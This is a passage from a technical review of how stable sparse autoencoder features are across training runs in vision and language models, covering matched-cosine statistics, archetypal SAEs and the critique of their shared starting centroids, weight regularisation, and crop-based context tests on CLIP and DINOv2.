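The formula slightly overestimates the average best match, which is closer to 0.12 and falls a little further with one-to-one pairing. A cosine of 0.54 is therefore far above chance, and random atoms would practically never reach 0.7. But trained atoms are not spread evenly over all directions. Two dictionaries whose atoms are concentrated in the same part of the space would match better than random ones even if no individual feature had returned.

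### Repeated training on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained each type of dictionary four times on the same ImageNet activations, changing only the seed. The table gives their results for DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and about 90% of the activations at zero. R² is the percentage of the variance in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. The last column, derived from a rank measure they report, is the share of the atoms' total squared length that lies along a single direction.

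| Method (vision, DINOv2) | Matched cosine | R² (%) | Squared length along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5 | 0.7% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9 | 0.8% |
| Plain SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9 | 1.2% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4 | 19% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5 | 15% |

The two NMF methods are variants of non-negative matrix factorisation that accept activation vectors with negative values. None of the three SAEs uses the archetypal constraint, which Fel and colleagues proposed to improve stability by tying atoms to the data. Convex NMF has a similar tie, because it builds each atom as a weighted combination of activation vectors with no negative weights. The ranking of the methods by stability is almost the reverse of their ranking by reconstruction. The pattern was similar on three other vision models, across five levels of sparsity, and when the researchers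 changed 5% or 10% of the training data.

The matrix factorisations reproduce most of their atoms by this measure. An average of 0.925 requires at least 75% of the pairs to reach the 0.7 threshold, since pairs below it contribute less than 0.7 each and the others at most 1. However, their atoms are also much more alike within a single dictionary, which makes them easier to match across runs. The last column implies that two atoms picked at random from the semi-NMF dictionary have a typical cosine (the root mean square) of between 0.19 and 0.43, compared with at most 0.08 or so in the TopK dictionary. This similarity probably doesn't explain all of the 0.925, since the remaining squared length spreads over many directions, but the chance level of 0.14 is too low for these dictionaries. A fairer baseline would be each atom's cosine with its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary.

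The stability of matrix factorisation is also less useful than it looks. Convex NMF misses almost half of the variance, and methods that capture only the few strongest patterns in the data, of which PCA is the extreme case, recover the same patterns more easily when training is repeated.

### Whether half the features are lost

Fel and colleagues interpret the TopK result, "as a first approximation", to mean that a new seed preserves half of the concepts and replaces the other half with unrelated ones. This is the first row of the four-atom table, but the average alone does not rule out the other rows. If the lost atoms match at the chance level of 0.14 and the rest match perfectly, the share $s$ of returning atoms solves $s + 0.14\,(1 - s) = 0.54$, which gives 47%. If the lost atoms instead have a cosine of 0.4 with their replacements, the share drops to 23%. With no assumption about the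 distribution, the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 could be anywhere from almost zero to 77%.

In the same study, the best-matched pair of TopK atoms had a cosine of 0.993, so at least one atom came back almost exactly. In one TopK dictionary, the second most important feature for the class "rabbit" had a cosine of only 0.58 with its closest counterpart in another run, and Fel and colleagues treat it as having no counterpart. Yet 0.58 is slightly above the average for the entire dictionary and far from orthogonal. If many lost features are like this one, fewer than half of the dictionary's features have returned.

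The number of active features may matter too. With 2,000 atoms and 90% of activations at zero, each patch token uses about 200 atoms, whereas the CLIP dictionaries of Ro and colleagues use about 30 per patch. In language models, agreement between seeds falls as the number of active features grows, so sparser vision dictionaries may be more stable than the figure of 0.54 suggests. Settling this would require the full distribution of matched cosines for DINOv2 and, better still, the correlations between the activations of matched features.

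### Near-copies and orphans in language models

Paulo and Belrose measured the distribution of cosine similarities between matched features in language models. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The distribution had two peaks, one for near-copies and one for "orphans", features that had little to do with their assigned partners. By their strict definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The share was 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model.

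Results from language models suggest that some features return when training is repeated and others do not, and that new features become rarer only slowly as runs are added. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell as SAEs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. Many unmatched features had explanations that predicted their activations well, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run can miss features that make sense to a person.

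Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active features per token. Features reappeared with an average probability of about 0.75, and roughly 52% were stable and 10% unstable. These results look much better than 30% or 42%, but the models and dictionaries differ, and the study compares only the atoms, not the encoder weights. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a null model, the stable share collapsed, so the agreement between seeds depends on something GPT-2 learned and not just on the SAE method.

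The two studies agree that TopK dictionaries become less reproducible as more features are active per token, and that SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable but explain less variance. In GPT-2, the unstable share of a TopK dictionary rose from 5% with 32 active features to 12% with 80. A plain L1 SAE with about 62 active features had only 0.3% unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64. Results about types of SAE do not always carry over from language to vision, however. On GPT-2, a JumpReLU SAE matched the explained variance of a TopK SAE (90%) with a third as many unstable features, while on DINOv2 the two types were equally unstable.

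The size of the dictionary also has no simple effect. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and Peng and colleagues found the same decline with text embeddings. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 and rose from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia. The share also varied by layer. With 16,384 atoms, it was 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but 3% in layer 10. A single number for the stability of SAEs would therefore be misleading even within language models.

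### Unstable atoms in stable subspaces

An atom can disappear because the new dictionary does not cover its part of the activation space or because it divides that part differently. The circle example showed that a different division is possible in theory, and Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2.

They found that in samples of equal size, the unstable atoms spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, against about 80%. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run captured nearly as much of the squared length of the unstable atoms in another run as they did in the original run. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms by their direction in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. So the individual unstable atoms change between runs, but the region they occupy stays largely the same.

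The region spans 59% of the dimensions, which weakens the result somewhat, because a random subspace of that size would capture 59% of any atom's squared length on average. The evidence is more convincing for small numbers of directions, where chance overlap is low. The classifier adds to this evidence because it must separate unstable atoms from all the others.

A synthetic test shows that a shared subspace can be enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional data from 100 known atoms, eighty in general directions and twenty confined to one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the eighty in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Rotation within the plane alone can't explain a rate this low, because four evenly spaced atoms pass the 0.7 threshold at any rotation. The SAEs must have placed fewer atoms there or mixed in directions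 from outside the plane. The test supports the general idea that features become irreproducible when too many share too few dimensions, but the mechanism is more complicated than in the circle example.

How much the loss of these features matters depends on what they contribute. In GPT-2, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues more than compensated for this difference by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and had only a modest effect on next-token prediction, while removing the stable features did much more damage. These tests used one language model and one dictionary at a time, so they don't establish whether removing a feature has the same effect with a dictionary from another seed.

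The content of the unstable features is another reason for caution about vision. Their automatic explanations often mention fragments of spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". The word "substring" appears in 39% of these explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. It's unclear what the visual equivalent of spelling would be. It could be fine texture or edge orientation. Edge orientation would be more troubling because a vision network may well depend on it.

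Gerasimov and colleagues also used the differences between runs to build a better dictionary. They pooled the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 atoms most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and almost the same explained variance. But during the brief training, some atoms drifted back towards less reproducible directions. Those directions evidently help with reconstruction, so the unstable part of a dictionary isn't just noise.

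### Crowded atoms return more often

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict from a single run which features will return. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for TopK SAEs on the language model Pythia-70m. They labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both of two other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out features with a match in only one. They then trained a simple classifier on six statistics from one run, including how often a feature is active, how strongly it activates, and how much worse the reconstruction is without it.

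The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best single statistic was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which reached 0.816 alone. Activation frequency reached only 0.610. Leaving out features between stable and unstable makes the task easier than it would be in practice, although the result held when Lim and colleagues labelled features with five seeds instead of three.

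Atoms with close neighbours returned more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought crowded regions would leave room for rotation, as on the circle. Two checks suggest that crowded atoms did not return more often merely because they had more chances of a similar match in the other dictionary. In one, the researchers rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance (0.501).

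The other check compared activations and found that matched stable features were active on the same tokens. Their median correlation was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. In the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, the correlation was higher, at 0.95. On the circle, by contrast, matched features half a step apart have a correlation below 0.5, so the stable features are not arbitrary divisions of a shared region.

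This shows that crowding alone does not stop features from returning. A dense region may contain many distinct features that each recur, such as names for related things, and an isolated atom may be an accident of initialisation. The subspace explanation could still hold for the features that fail to return, because the activation check covered only stable ones. For vision, it would be useful to know whether crowded orientation features each recur, as those names do, or behave like the circle.

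The classifier should not be used on a vision transformer without adjustment. It worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as on the original, but on GPT-2 it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. When Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2, the score rose to 0.772. They also found that fewer features were stable when more were active per token. With 64 active features per token, 64% of all features were stable, and with 128, 56% were. With 256, in a space of 512 dimensions, only 3.4% were stable, partly because most features had died, but even among the live features the share was only 16%.

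### What more training data changes

A dictionary could also fail to return because training stopped too early. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared language-model SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of shared features rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

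Reconstruction improved much less, because it was good almost from the start. On Qwen3-8B, another language model, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved at least 98.4% of the model's ability to predict text, compared with about 99% for the reference, but they shared only 1.1% of their features with the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that the features have stabilized.

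The smallest Gemma dictionary is also a real example of the second row in the four-atom table. Its average matched cosine was 0.454, not far below the TopK figure for DINOv2, but only 2.2% of its features counted as shared. So the two-peaked distribution that Paulo and Belrose found after long training does not always appear. An average near 0.5 can come mainly from mediocre matches, which is the strongest reason not to read 0.54 as "half the concepts".

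These comparisons vary the amount of data but not the seed, and the dictionaries may not have started independently. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. This would be extremely rare by chance among thousands of features, so the SAEs probably began from the same random weights, which can itself produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose raise this objection against an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, after learning that the developers had used one seed for all the SAEs. The order of the data raises a weaker form of the same concern. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all held it fixed between seeds, and Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes the dictionaries easier to match.

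Longer training helps up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell quickly at first as the training data grew from 10 million tokens, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such a limit. They prove that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the one trained on all of it, provided that both use the same objective, the samples are representative, training finds the optimum, and the optimum is unique apart from the order of its features. More data can make the samples more representative, but it cannot make the optimum unique if the objective allows several.

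Too little training is unlikely to explain the DINOv2 result. Fel and colleagues trained their dictionaries for 50 passes over ImageNet, with more than 250 million patch tokens in each pass, although the repeated passes added no new images.

### Image features against text features

Variation between seeds is also a baseline for other comparisons, since a difference between two dictionaries is meaningful only if it exceeds what a new seed would produce. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used this baseline to study vision-language models such as CLIP, which map an image and its caption to separate vectors in a shared space. They trained separate SAEs on the image vectors and the caption vectors, with two seeds for each. They then selected pairs of features whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.6 and measured the cosine distance (one minus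 the cosine similarity) between their atoms.

| Dictionaries compared | Average cosine distance | Equivalent cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Image and image, different seeds (vision) | 0.168 | 0.83 |
| Text and text, different seeds (language) | 0.170 | 0.83 |
| Image and text (vision and language) | 0.560 | 0.44 |

An image feature and a text feature that are active on the same image-caption pairs are much further apart in direction than two versions of the same image feature. In one example, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. The seed accounts for some of the gap. When Lee and colleagues kept only feature pairs in which both features ranked among the most reproducible 5% of their own kind, the average distance fell to about 0.27, still well above zero. However, this subset makes up only 4% of the feature pairs, and its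 features may be unusual in other ways.

Selecting pairs by correlation could also distort the comparison, because two image dictionaries may contain many pairs with correlations near 1 while image-text pairs cluster just above 0.6. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 65 human-labelled object categories. For each category, they separately chose the image feature and the text feature that best identified it. The average distance between the two was 0.51, so the gap does not depend on pairing features by activation.

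The image-image distance of 0.168 does not show greater stability in vision than Fel and colleagues' 0.54, because Lee and colleagues' average leaves out every feature that had no strongly correlated partner in the other run. Fel and colleagues' average counts such features as poor matches. Lee and colleagues' SAEs also received only one vector per image, so the result does not show how reproducible patch-level features are.

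## Training methods that tie the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE can learn atoms that point in any direction, and many of the atoms differ between two runs on the same DINOv2 activations. To reduce this variation, Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE, which builds every atom from activation vectors that the network produced. They hoped that runs using the same vectors would learn the same atoms.

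### Atoms as mixtures of activations

The idea comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman published in 1994. Fel and colleagues write the dictionary as

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1,$$

where the rows of $A$ are activation vectors and each row of $W$ holds the mixing weights for one atom. A matrix with such rows is called row-stochastic. The set of all possible mixtures is the *convex hull* of the data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

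ImageNet yields hundreds of millions of patch tokens, too many for $W$ to have a column for each. Fel and colleagues therefore cluster the activations with K-means and keep only the 32,000 centroids, as the rows of a matrix $C$. The atoms are the rows of $D = WC$. At each training step, the program sets negative entries of $W$ to zero, divides each row by its sum, forms the dictionary and reconstructs the activations from the codes of an ordinary TopK encoder. Training updates $W$ and the encoder but leaves $C$ fixed. Even after clustering, a dictionary of 2,000 atoms has 64 million mixing weights, compared with about 1.5 million parameters in a free dictionary of the same size.

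Centroids are averages, so they lie inside the cloud of data and their hull misses its outer parts. The *relaxed* archetypal SAE compensates with a small correction to each atom,

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert_2 \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ limits how far an atom can move away from its mixture.

The constraint can exclude the true atoms, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose every activation vector contains both of two true atoms, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each with a strength between 1 and 3. The data fill a square with opposite corners at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$. Every vector in this square points between 18 and 72 degrees from the horizontal axis, so an archetypal dictionary cannot contain either true atom. If the centroids are the centres of the square's four quarters, the range narrows to between 31 and 59 degrees, and the dictionary can reach the true atoms only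 if $\delta$ is at least 1.5. Without relaxation, the method can find a true atom only if some activation vectors contain that atom and nothing else.

If we subtract the average vector $(2, 2)$ from the data, the square surrounds the origin, and mixtures of its points can have any direction. The same happens in high dimensions if the data have zero mean and the centroids span the space. The centroids, weighted by cluster size, average to the mean of the data, so the origin then lies inside their hull. The constraint then limits only the atoms' lengths, which don't affect the matched cosine.

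Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain the method's stability in *Archetypal SAEs*, a non-technical account of the work, by saying that an atom "can no longer float off arbitrarily into the embedding space". But they also state that they standardised the activations, which includes subtracting the mean. The convex hull of such data excludes no direction, so any gain in stability would have to come from something else in the training.

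### The gain on DINOv2

The relaxed archetypal SAE is far more stable than the TopK SAE on the same activations and reconstructs them almost as well. Both dictionaries in the table have 2,000 atoms.

| DINOv2 (vision) | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cosine between runs | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| R² (%) | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| Average cosine between an atom and the nearest real activation vector | 0.45 | 0.94 |
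| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.9 |
| Coherence | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The stable rank is the atoms' total squared length divided by the largest part of it along any one direction. The coherence is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms of one dictionary. Convex NMF was as stable as the archetypal SAE but far less accurate, so the archetypal SAE's combination of stability and accuracy is new.

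Fel and colleagues see a further advantage in atoms that lie close to real activations, because changing an activation along a direction unrelated to the data may not engage any mechanism in the network. This concern is reasonable, but closeness to the data is a questionable advantage if activations are sums of many features. A sum of 200 equally strong, perpendicular atoms has a cosine of only 0.07 with each of them. Real features vary in strength, so some activations will resemble a single atom more closely. Still, an average cosine of 0.94 suggests that many archetypal atoms resemble whole activations more than the individual features that might make up those activations.

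### Runs that started from the same dictionary

In the code that Fel and colleagues print, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so an untrained dictionary of 2,000 atoms consists of the first 2,000 centroids. If two runs use the same centroids in the same order, they start with identical dictionaries and a matched cosine of exactly 1. The software doesn't require runs to share centroids. According to the documentation of the Kempner Institute's *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary*, the user supplies the points and could supply different ones for each run.

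In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined the public code and concluded that the archetypal runs all used the same centroids. The runs differed in data order and encoder weights, which affect the dictionary only once training begins. The TopK runs started from random atoms, so the comparison between 0.927 and 0.542 changes both the constraint and the starting point.

To separate them, Brzozowski and Chung trained an ordinary TopK SAE whose atoms started at the same centroids, but without the archetypal constraint. They used the public example notebook, which contains DINOv2 activations for rabbit images only, and repeated the test on the language model Pythia-160m. Their distances are converted to matched cosines in the table.

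| Method and starting atoms | DINOv2 (vision), matched cosine | DINOv2, R² (%) | Pythia-160m (language), matched cosine | Pythia-160m, R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.567 | 57.3 | 0.800 | 93.7 |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.757 | 54.2 | 0.830 | 75.8 |
| TopK, shared centroids | 0.932 | 57.0 | 0.888 | 91.4 |

With the same starting atoms, the unconstrained SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. In this setting, the shared start rather than the constraint accounts for the whole gain in stability. However, the vision experiment covers only one class of image with one choice of hyperparameters, and its R² of 54% to 57% is far below the original study's 89%, so the constraint might behave differently at full scale.

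Archetypal SAEs also need to be tested from different starting points. Brzozowski and Chung did this on Pythia-160m, giving each run its own random $W$ and $\Lambda$ but the same centroids. Over 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance between an atom and its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal runs converged more slowly than the unconstrained ones.

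This result seems less decisive than Brzozowski and Chung claim. If the random weights spread over most of the 4,096 centroids, each starting atom was an average of thousands of centroids and lay close to the overall mean. This poor starting point could explain some of the slow convergence. A fairer test would start each atom at a single centroid and give each run its own clustering.

Fel and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries, but it is too loose to be useful. For 2,000 atoms mixed from 32,000 unit vectors, the bound is 16,000 even when the data are identical, although two such dictionaries can never be more than about 89 apart.

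### Could the geometry alone produce 0.927?

The low stable rank may also mean that the atoms all point in similar directions, in which case atoms from two runs would look alike even if the runs had not recovered the same features. Brzozowski and Chung found that the DINOv2 centroids used to build the atoms had an average pairwise cosine of 0.298, which dropped to about zero once they subtracted the mean. The original paper describes this subtraction, but they did not find it in the public notebook or library.

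A direction common to both runs raises the matched cosine, but not enough to explain a score of 0.927. A stable rank of 5.9 means that 17% of the atoms' squared length lies along one direction, so a shared direction can add at most 0.17. If the remaining parts of the atoms were unrelated and spread over about 300 dimensions, the best chance matches would bring the total to between 0.3 and 0.4. The coherence of 0.97 adds little, since a single pair of near-duplicates is enough to produce it. The score therefore requires real correspondence between the runs, but it is unclear whether that correspondence came from the data or from the shared centroids.

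One could check this estimate with the random rotation that Lim and colleagues used as a null model. For DINOv2, the rotation should leave the common direction unchanged so that the null model includes that direction's contribution.

Comparing archetypal and TopK SAEs on the full ImageNet activations, each with shared and with separate centroids, would settle whether the archetypal constraint itself improves stability. With separate centroids, each run would cluster its own sample of images and initialize its atoms from the resulting centroids. If the archetypal runs then agreed more than the TopK runs, the improvement would be due to the constraint. On DINOv2, the only missing condition is the archetypal SAE with separate centroids.

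Starting both runs from the same centroids makes it easier to keep the old labels when retraining a dictionary on slightly different images. But the resulting agreement between the dictionaries is no more evidence about the vision network than agreement between two runs with the same seed.

### Alignment with a classifier's own directions

Stability aside, archetypal atoms might still describe the network better. The *plausibility benchmark* tests this in the last layer of a classifier, where the network has one weight vector $v_i$ for each of its $c$ classes. The score is the average cosine between each class vector and the atom closest to it,

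$$P = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_c}{c}, \qquad s_i = \max_j\, \cos(v_i, D_j).$$

A high score means that the dictionary contains directions the classifier demonstrably uses. Fel and colleagues tested dictionaries of seven sizes on three classifiers. The table covers the smallest and largest sizes.

| Network and number of atoms | TopK SAE | Archetypal, δ = 0 | Relaxed, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, 512 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
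| ConvNeXt, 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, 512 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50, 32,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ViT, 512 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| ViT, 32,000 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The archetypal dictionaries usually score much higher than TopK. The exceptions are on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, where relaxed versions with $\delta$ of 0.1 or 1 scored below TopK at both 512 and about 1,000 atoms. With 32,000 atoms, the loosest constraint scored best on all three networks, so staying strictly inside the hull did not produce the highest alignment.

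Some of the score is due to chance, because a larger dictionary has more candidate atoms for each class. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 512 random atoms has an average cosine of about 0.11 with a given vector, and the best among 32,000 has about 0.15. For a ViT of that width, the small TopK dictionary scores barely above chance, while the large archetypal dictionaries score far above it.

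The starting point could also matter. A classifier's weight vector for "rabbit" probably points roughly towards the average activation of rabbit images, and a K-means centroid may already be close to that average. The ResNet scores are some evidence for this. With only 512 atoms for 1,000 ImageNet classes, several classes must share an atom, yet the score is almost as high as with 32,000 atoms. Scoring the centroids before training, and a TopK SAE that starts from them, would show how much the constraint adds.

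### Finding the objects in a collage

The *soft identifiability benchmark* uses images whose contents are known in advance. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages with an image generator, each with its own theme, such as gems, birds or playing cards. Every collage combines four objects from a stock of 9 to 20. The SAE trains on 2,000 collages from a set, and another 2,000 serve as the test. For each object $j$, the benchmark looks for the feature $i$ and threshold $\lambda$ that best indicate whether the object is present:

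$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\,i}\ \Pr\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation and $y_j$ is 1 if the collage contains the object and 0 otherwise.

On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached an average accuracy of 0.94 and the TopK SAE 0.81. The gap was similar on ResNet-50, SigLIP (a model trained to match images with text) and a ViT. It is more meaningful than it looks because a feature that never fires can also score well. Such a feature is right 80% of the time when a collage shows 4 of 20 objects, and 56% of the time when it shows 4 of 9. TopK may do little better than that on the larger sets, whereas the archetypal SAE clearly finds the objects.

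The task is much easier than decomposing patch tokens, though. Fel and colleagues pooled the activations, so each collage gave one vector. If pooling roughly averages the vectors of the four objects, the data are the kind of mixtures that archetypal analysis assumes. They also gave each dictionary exactly as many atoms as there were objects, but nobody knows the right number for natural images. With at most 20 atoms in hundreds of dimensions, the dictionaries also don't need superposition. As with plausibility, a TopK SAE that starts from the centroids would be the natural comparison. K-means itself scored only 0.77, but it assigns each image to one cluster, so it cannot separate the four objects in a collage.

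### Archetypal dictionaries in later vision research

Later studies soon adopted the method. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 archetypal atoms on DINOv2. They chose this method because earlier SAEs had been unstable. Their dictionary used 128,000 centroids and eight active features per token, and it explained more than 88% of the variance. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another relaxed archetypal SAE on DINOv2, with 32,000 atoms and five active features per token. If the stability came from shared centroids, these dictionaries may still be useful, but the original stability figure does not show that a separate run with new centroids would find the same concepts.

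*Into the Rabbit Hull* also draws conclusions about DINOv2 from the geometry of the dictionary. Fel, Wang and colleagues found clusters of similar atoms and a few directions that held much of the total variance, whereas the usual theory of superposition predicts nearly perpendicular atoms. Some pairs of atoms pointed in almost opposite directions and represented the two ends of one scale. They propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures, for example one that places it near "rabbit" among animals and one that places it near "brown" among colours. On this view, a concept is a region around a typical point rather than a single direction.

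The proposal fits how self-attention works, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the network adds up the outputs of the heads. The geometric evidence is harder to interpret, because the dictionary consists of mixtures by design. In the earlier comparison on the same network, the stable rank was 142 for TopK and 6 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, so the choice of method strongly affects how similar the atoms look. The atoms in the new study started at random and became more alike during training, so the starting point cannot be the only cause of their similarity, but the constraint still could be. Finding the same clusters in an unconstrained dictionary would be better evidence that they are a property of DINOv2.

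### Penalising large weights

A cheaper route needs no clustering and only one additional term in the training objective. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add

$$\lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2\big)$$

to the loss, where each term is a sum of squared weights. When many dictionaries reconstruct the data about equally well, the penalty favours those with small weights, which leaves the outcome less to chance. If training also fixes every atom at length one, as many SAEs do, the second term is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder.

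Jedryszek and Crook first trained SAEs directly on the pixels of MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They counted a feature as shared between seeds by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition. With atoms of length one and encoder weights that started as a copy of the atoms, the penalty raised the shared portion of live features from under 2% to 22.5%. The average cosine between a feature and its best match fell from 0.48 to 0.39, so that measure alone would have made the improvement look like a decline. The average probably fell because it covered the whole dictionary, including many dead features.

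The main experiment used TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with three seeds. The shared portion of live features rose from under 2% to about 35% at all four levels of sparsity. But the penalty also left most of the dictionary dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 features still live at 40 active features per token. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from fewer than 330 to roughly 600.

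The surviving features also steered the model more effectively. When Jedryszek and Crook added a feature's atom to the model's activations while it generated text, the text shifted towards the expected concept in 13.0% of samples, compared with 6.3% for features trained without the penalty. These figures exclude features for which a language model failed to produce a valid description, which were 115 of the 300 regularised features in the sample and none of the unregularised ones.

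Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size. That would fit the finding in several language and text models that smaller dictionaries agree better between seeds. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features would test this, but they leave that to future work. They also did not test any vision network, and MNIST pixels are a weak substitute for patch tokens, which already carry context from the rest of the image. It would take little compute to run the test on DINOv2 by training a regularised SAE and an ordinary one with the same number of live features, each from several random starts.

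## What happens to a feature when its surroundings change

One way to test a feature's stability is to retrain the SAE and keep the images the same. Another is to keep the network and dictionary fixed and change the image around a patch. A feature that represents what its patch shows should respond much as before, but one that depends on the rest of the scene may weaken, disappear or become active elsewhere in the image. Researchers usually name a feature after the patches where it is most active, so the name may miss this dependence on the scene.

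### Cutting concepts out of images

Early automatic methods for finding visual concepts removed the surroundings. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which takes fifty images of one class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It enlarges every segment to the input size of Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier, fills the rest of the frame with grey and runs the result through the classifier. ACE then uses k-means to group segments with similar activations and treats each group as a concept.

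The groups made sense to people. About thirty participants picked the odd one out among six segments, and were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. The network could also recognise some classes from little more than these concepts. When Ghorbani and colleagues pasted a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image, Inception-V3 recognised more than 80% of the images for 20 of the 100 classes.

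A segment on its own may not produce the same activations as it did in the photograph. With fifty segments per image, the average segment covers 2% of the area, so resizing it to fill the frame magnifies it about seven times in each direction. A wheel becomes as large as a car and loses the surrounding road and bodywork, which affect the activations at the wheel's position in the original. Ghorbani and colleagues say that their similarity measure works best for classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and aspect ratio.

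Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, objected to the grey filling because it can introduce artefacts. *CRAFT* instead enlarges plain rectangular crops, averages each crop's activations over all positions (in a convolutional network) and decomposes the averages with NMF. They argue that crops are not unusual inputs for modern classifiers, which train on cropped images. This is reasonable as long as the crops are about as large as those in training. But the same training rewards a network for predicting "dog" from an ear, so the network may learn to infer what lies outside the frame. Cropping would then remove the surrounding pixels but not all the information about them.

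Neither method can compare the same patch in two contexts, because enlarging the crop changes the patch. In a vision transformer, doubling the crop's width and height spreads the content of one patch over four.

### The same patches in two crops

Ro and colleagues avoid enlargement by using the two overlapping crops described in the first section. For CLIP-B/16, the smallest of their CLIP models, they resize the image to 240 × 240 pixels, one patch wider and taller than the network's input. They cut one 224 × 224 square from the top left corner and another from the bottom right, run both through the network, and compare what it computes for the 169 shared patches. Each crop has 27 patches that the other lacks, so about 14% of the input changes, all along the border.

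Ro and colleagues first used the crops to study outlier tokens, which are patch tokens with unusually large norms that tend to occur in empty background. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they measured the class token's attention to each shared patch. They separated attention to outlier tokens from attention to ordinary ones and scaled each part to sum to one. They then measured how far each part moved between the crops using the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to turn one attention map into the other. Work is the amount of attention moved times the distance it moves, measured in patch widths.

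| Network | Ordinary tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.33 | 4.41 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 6.96 |
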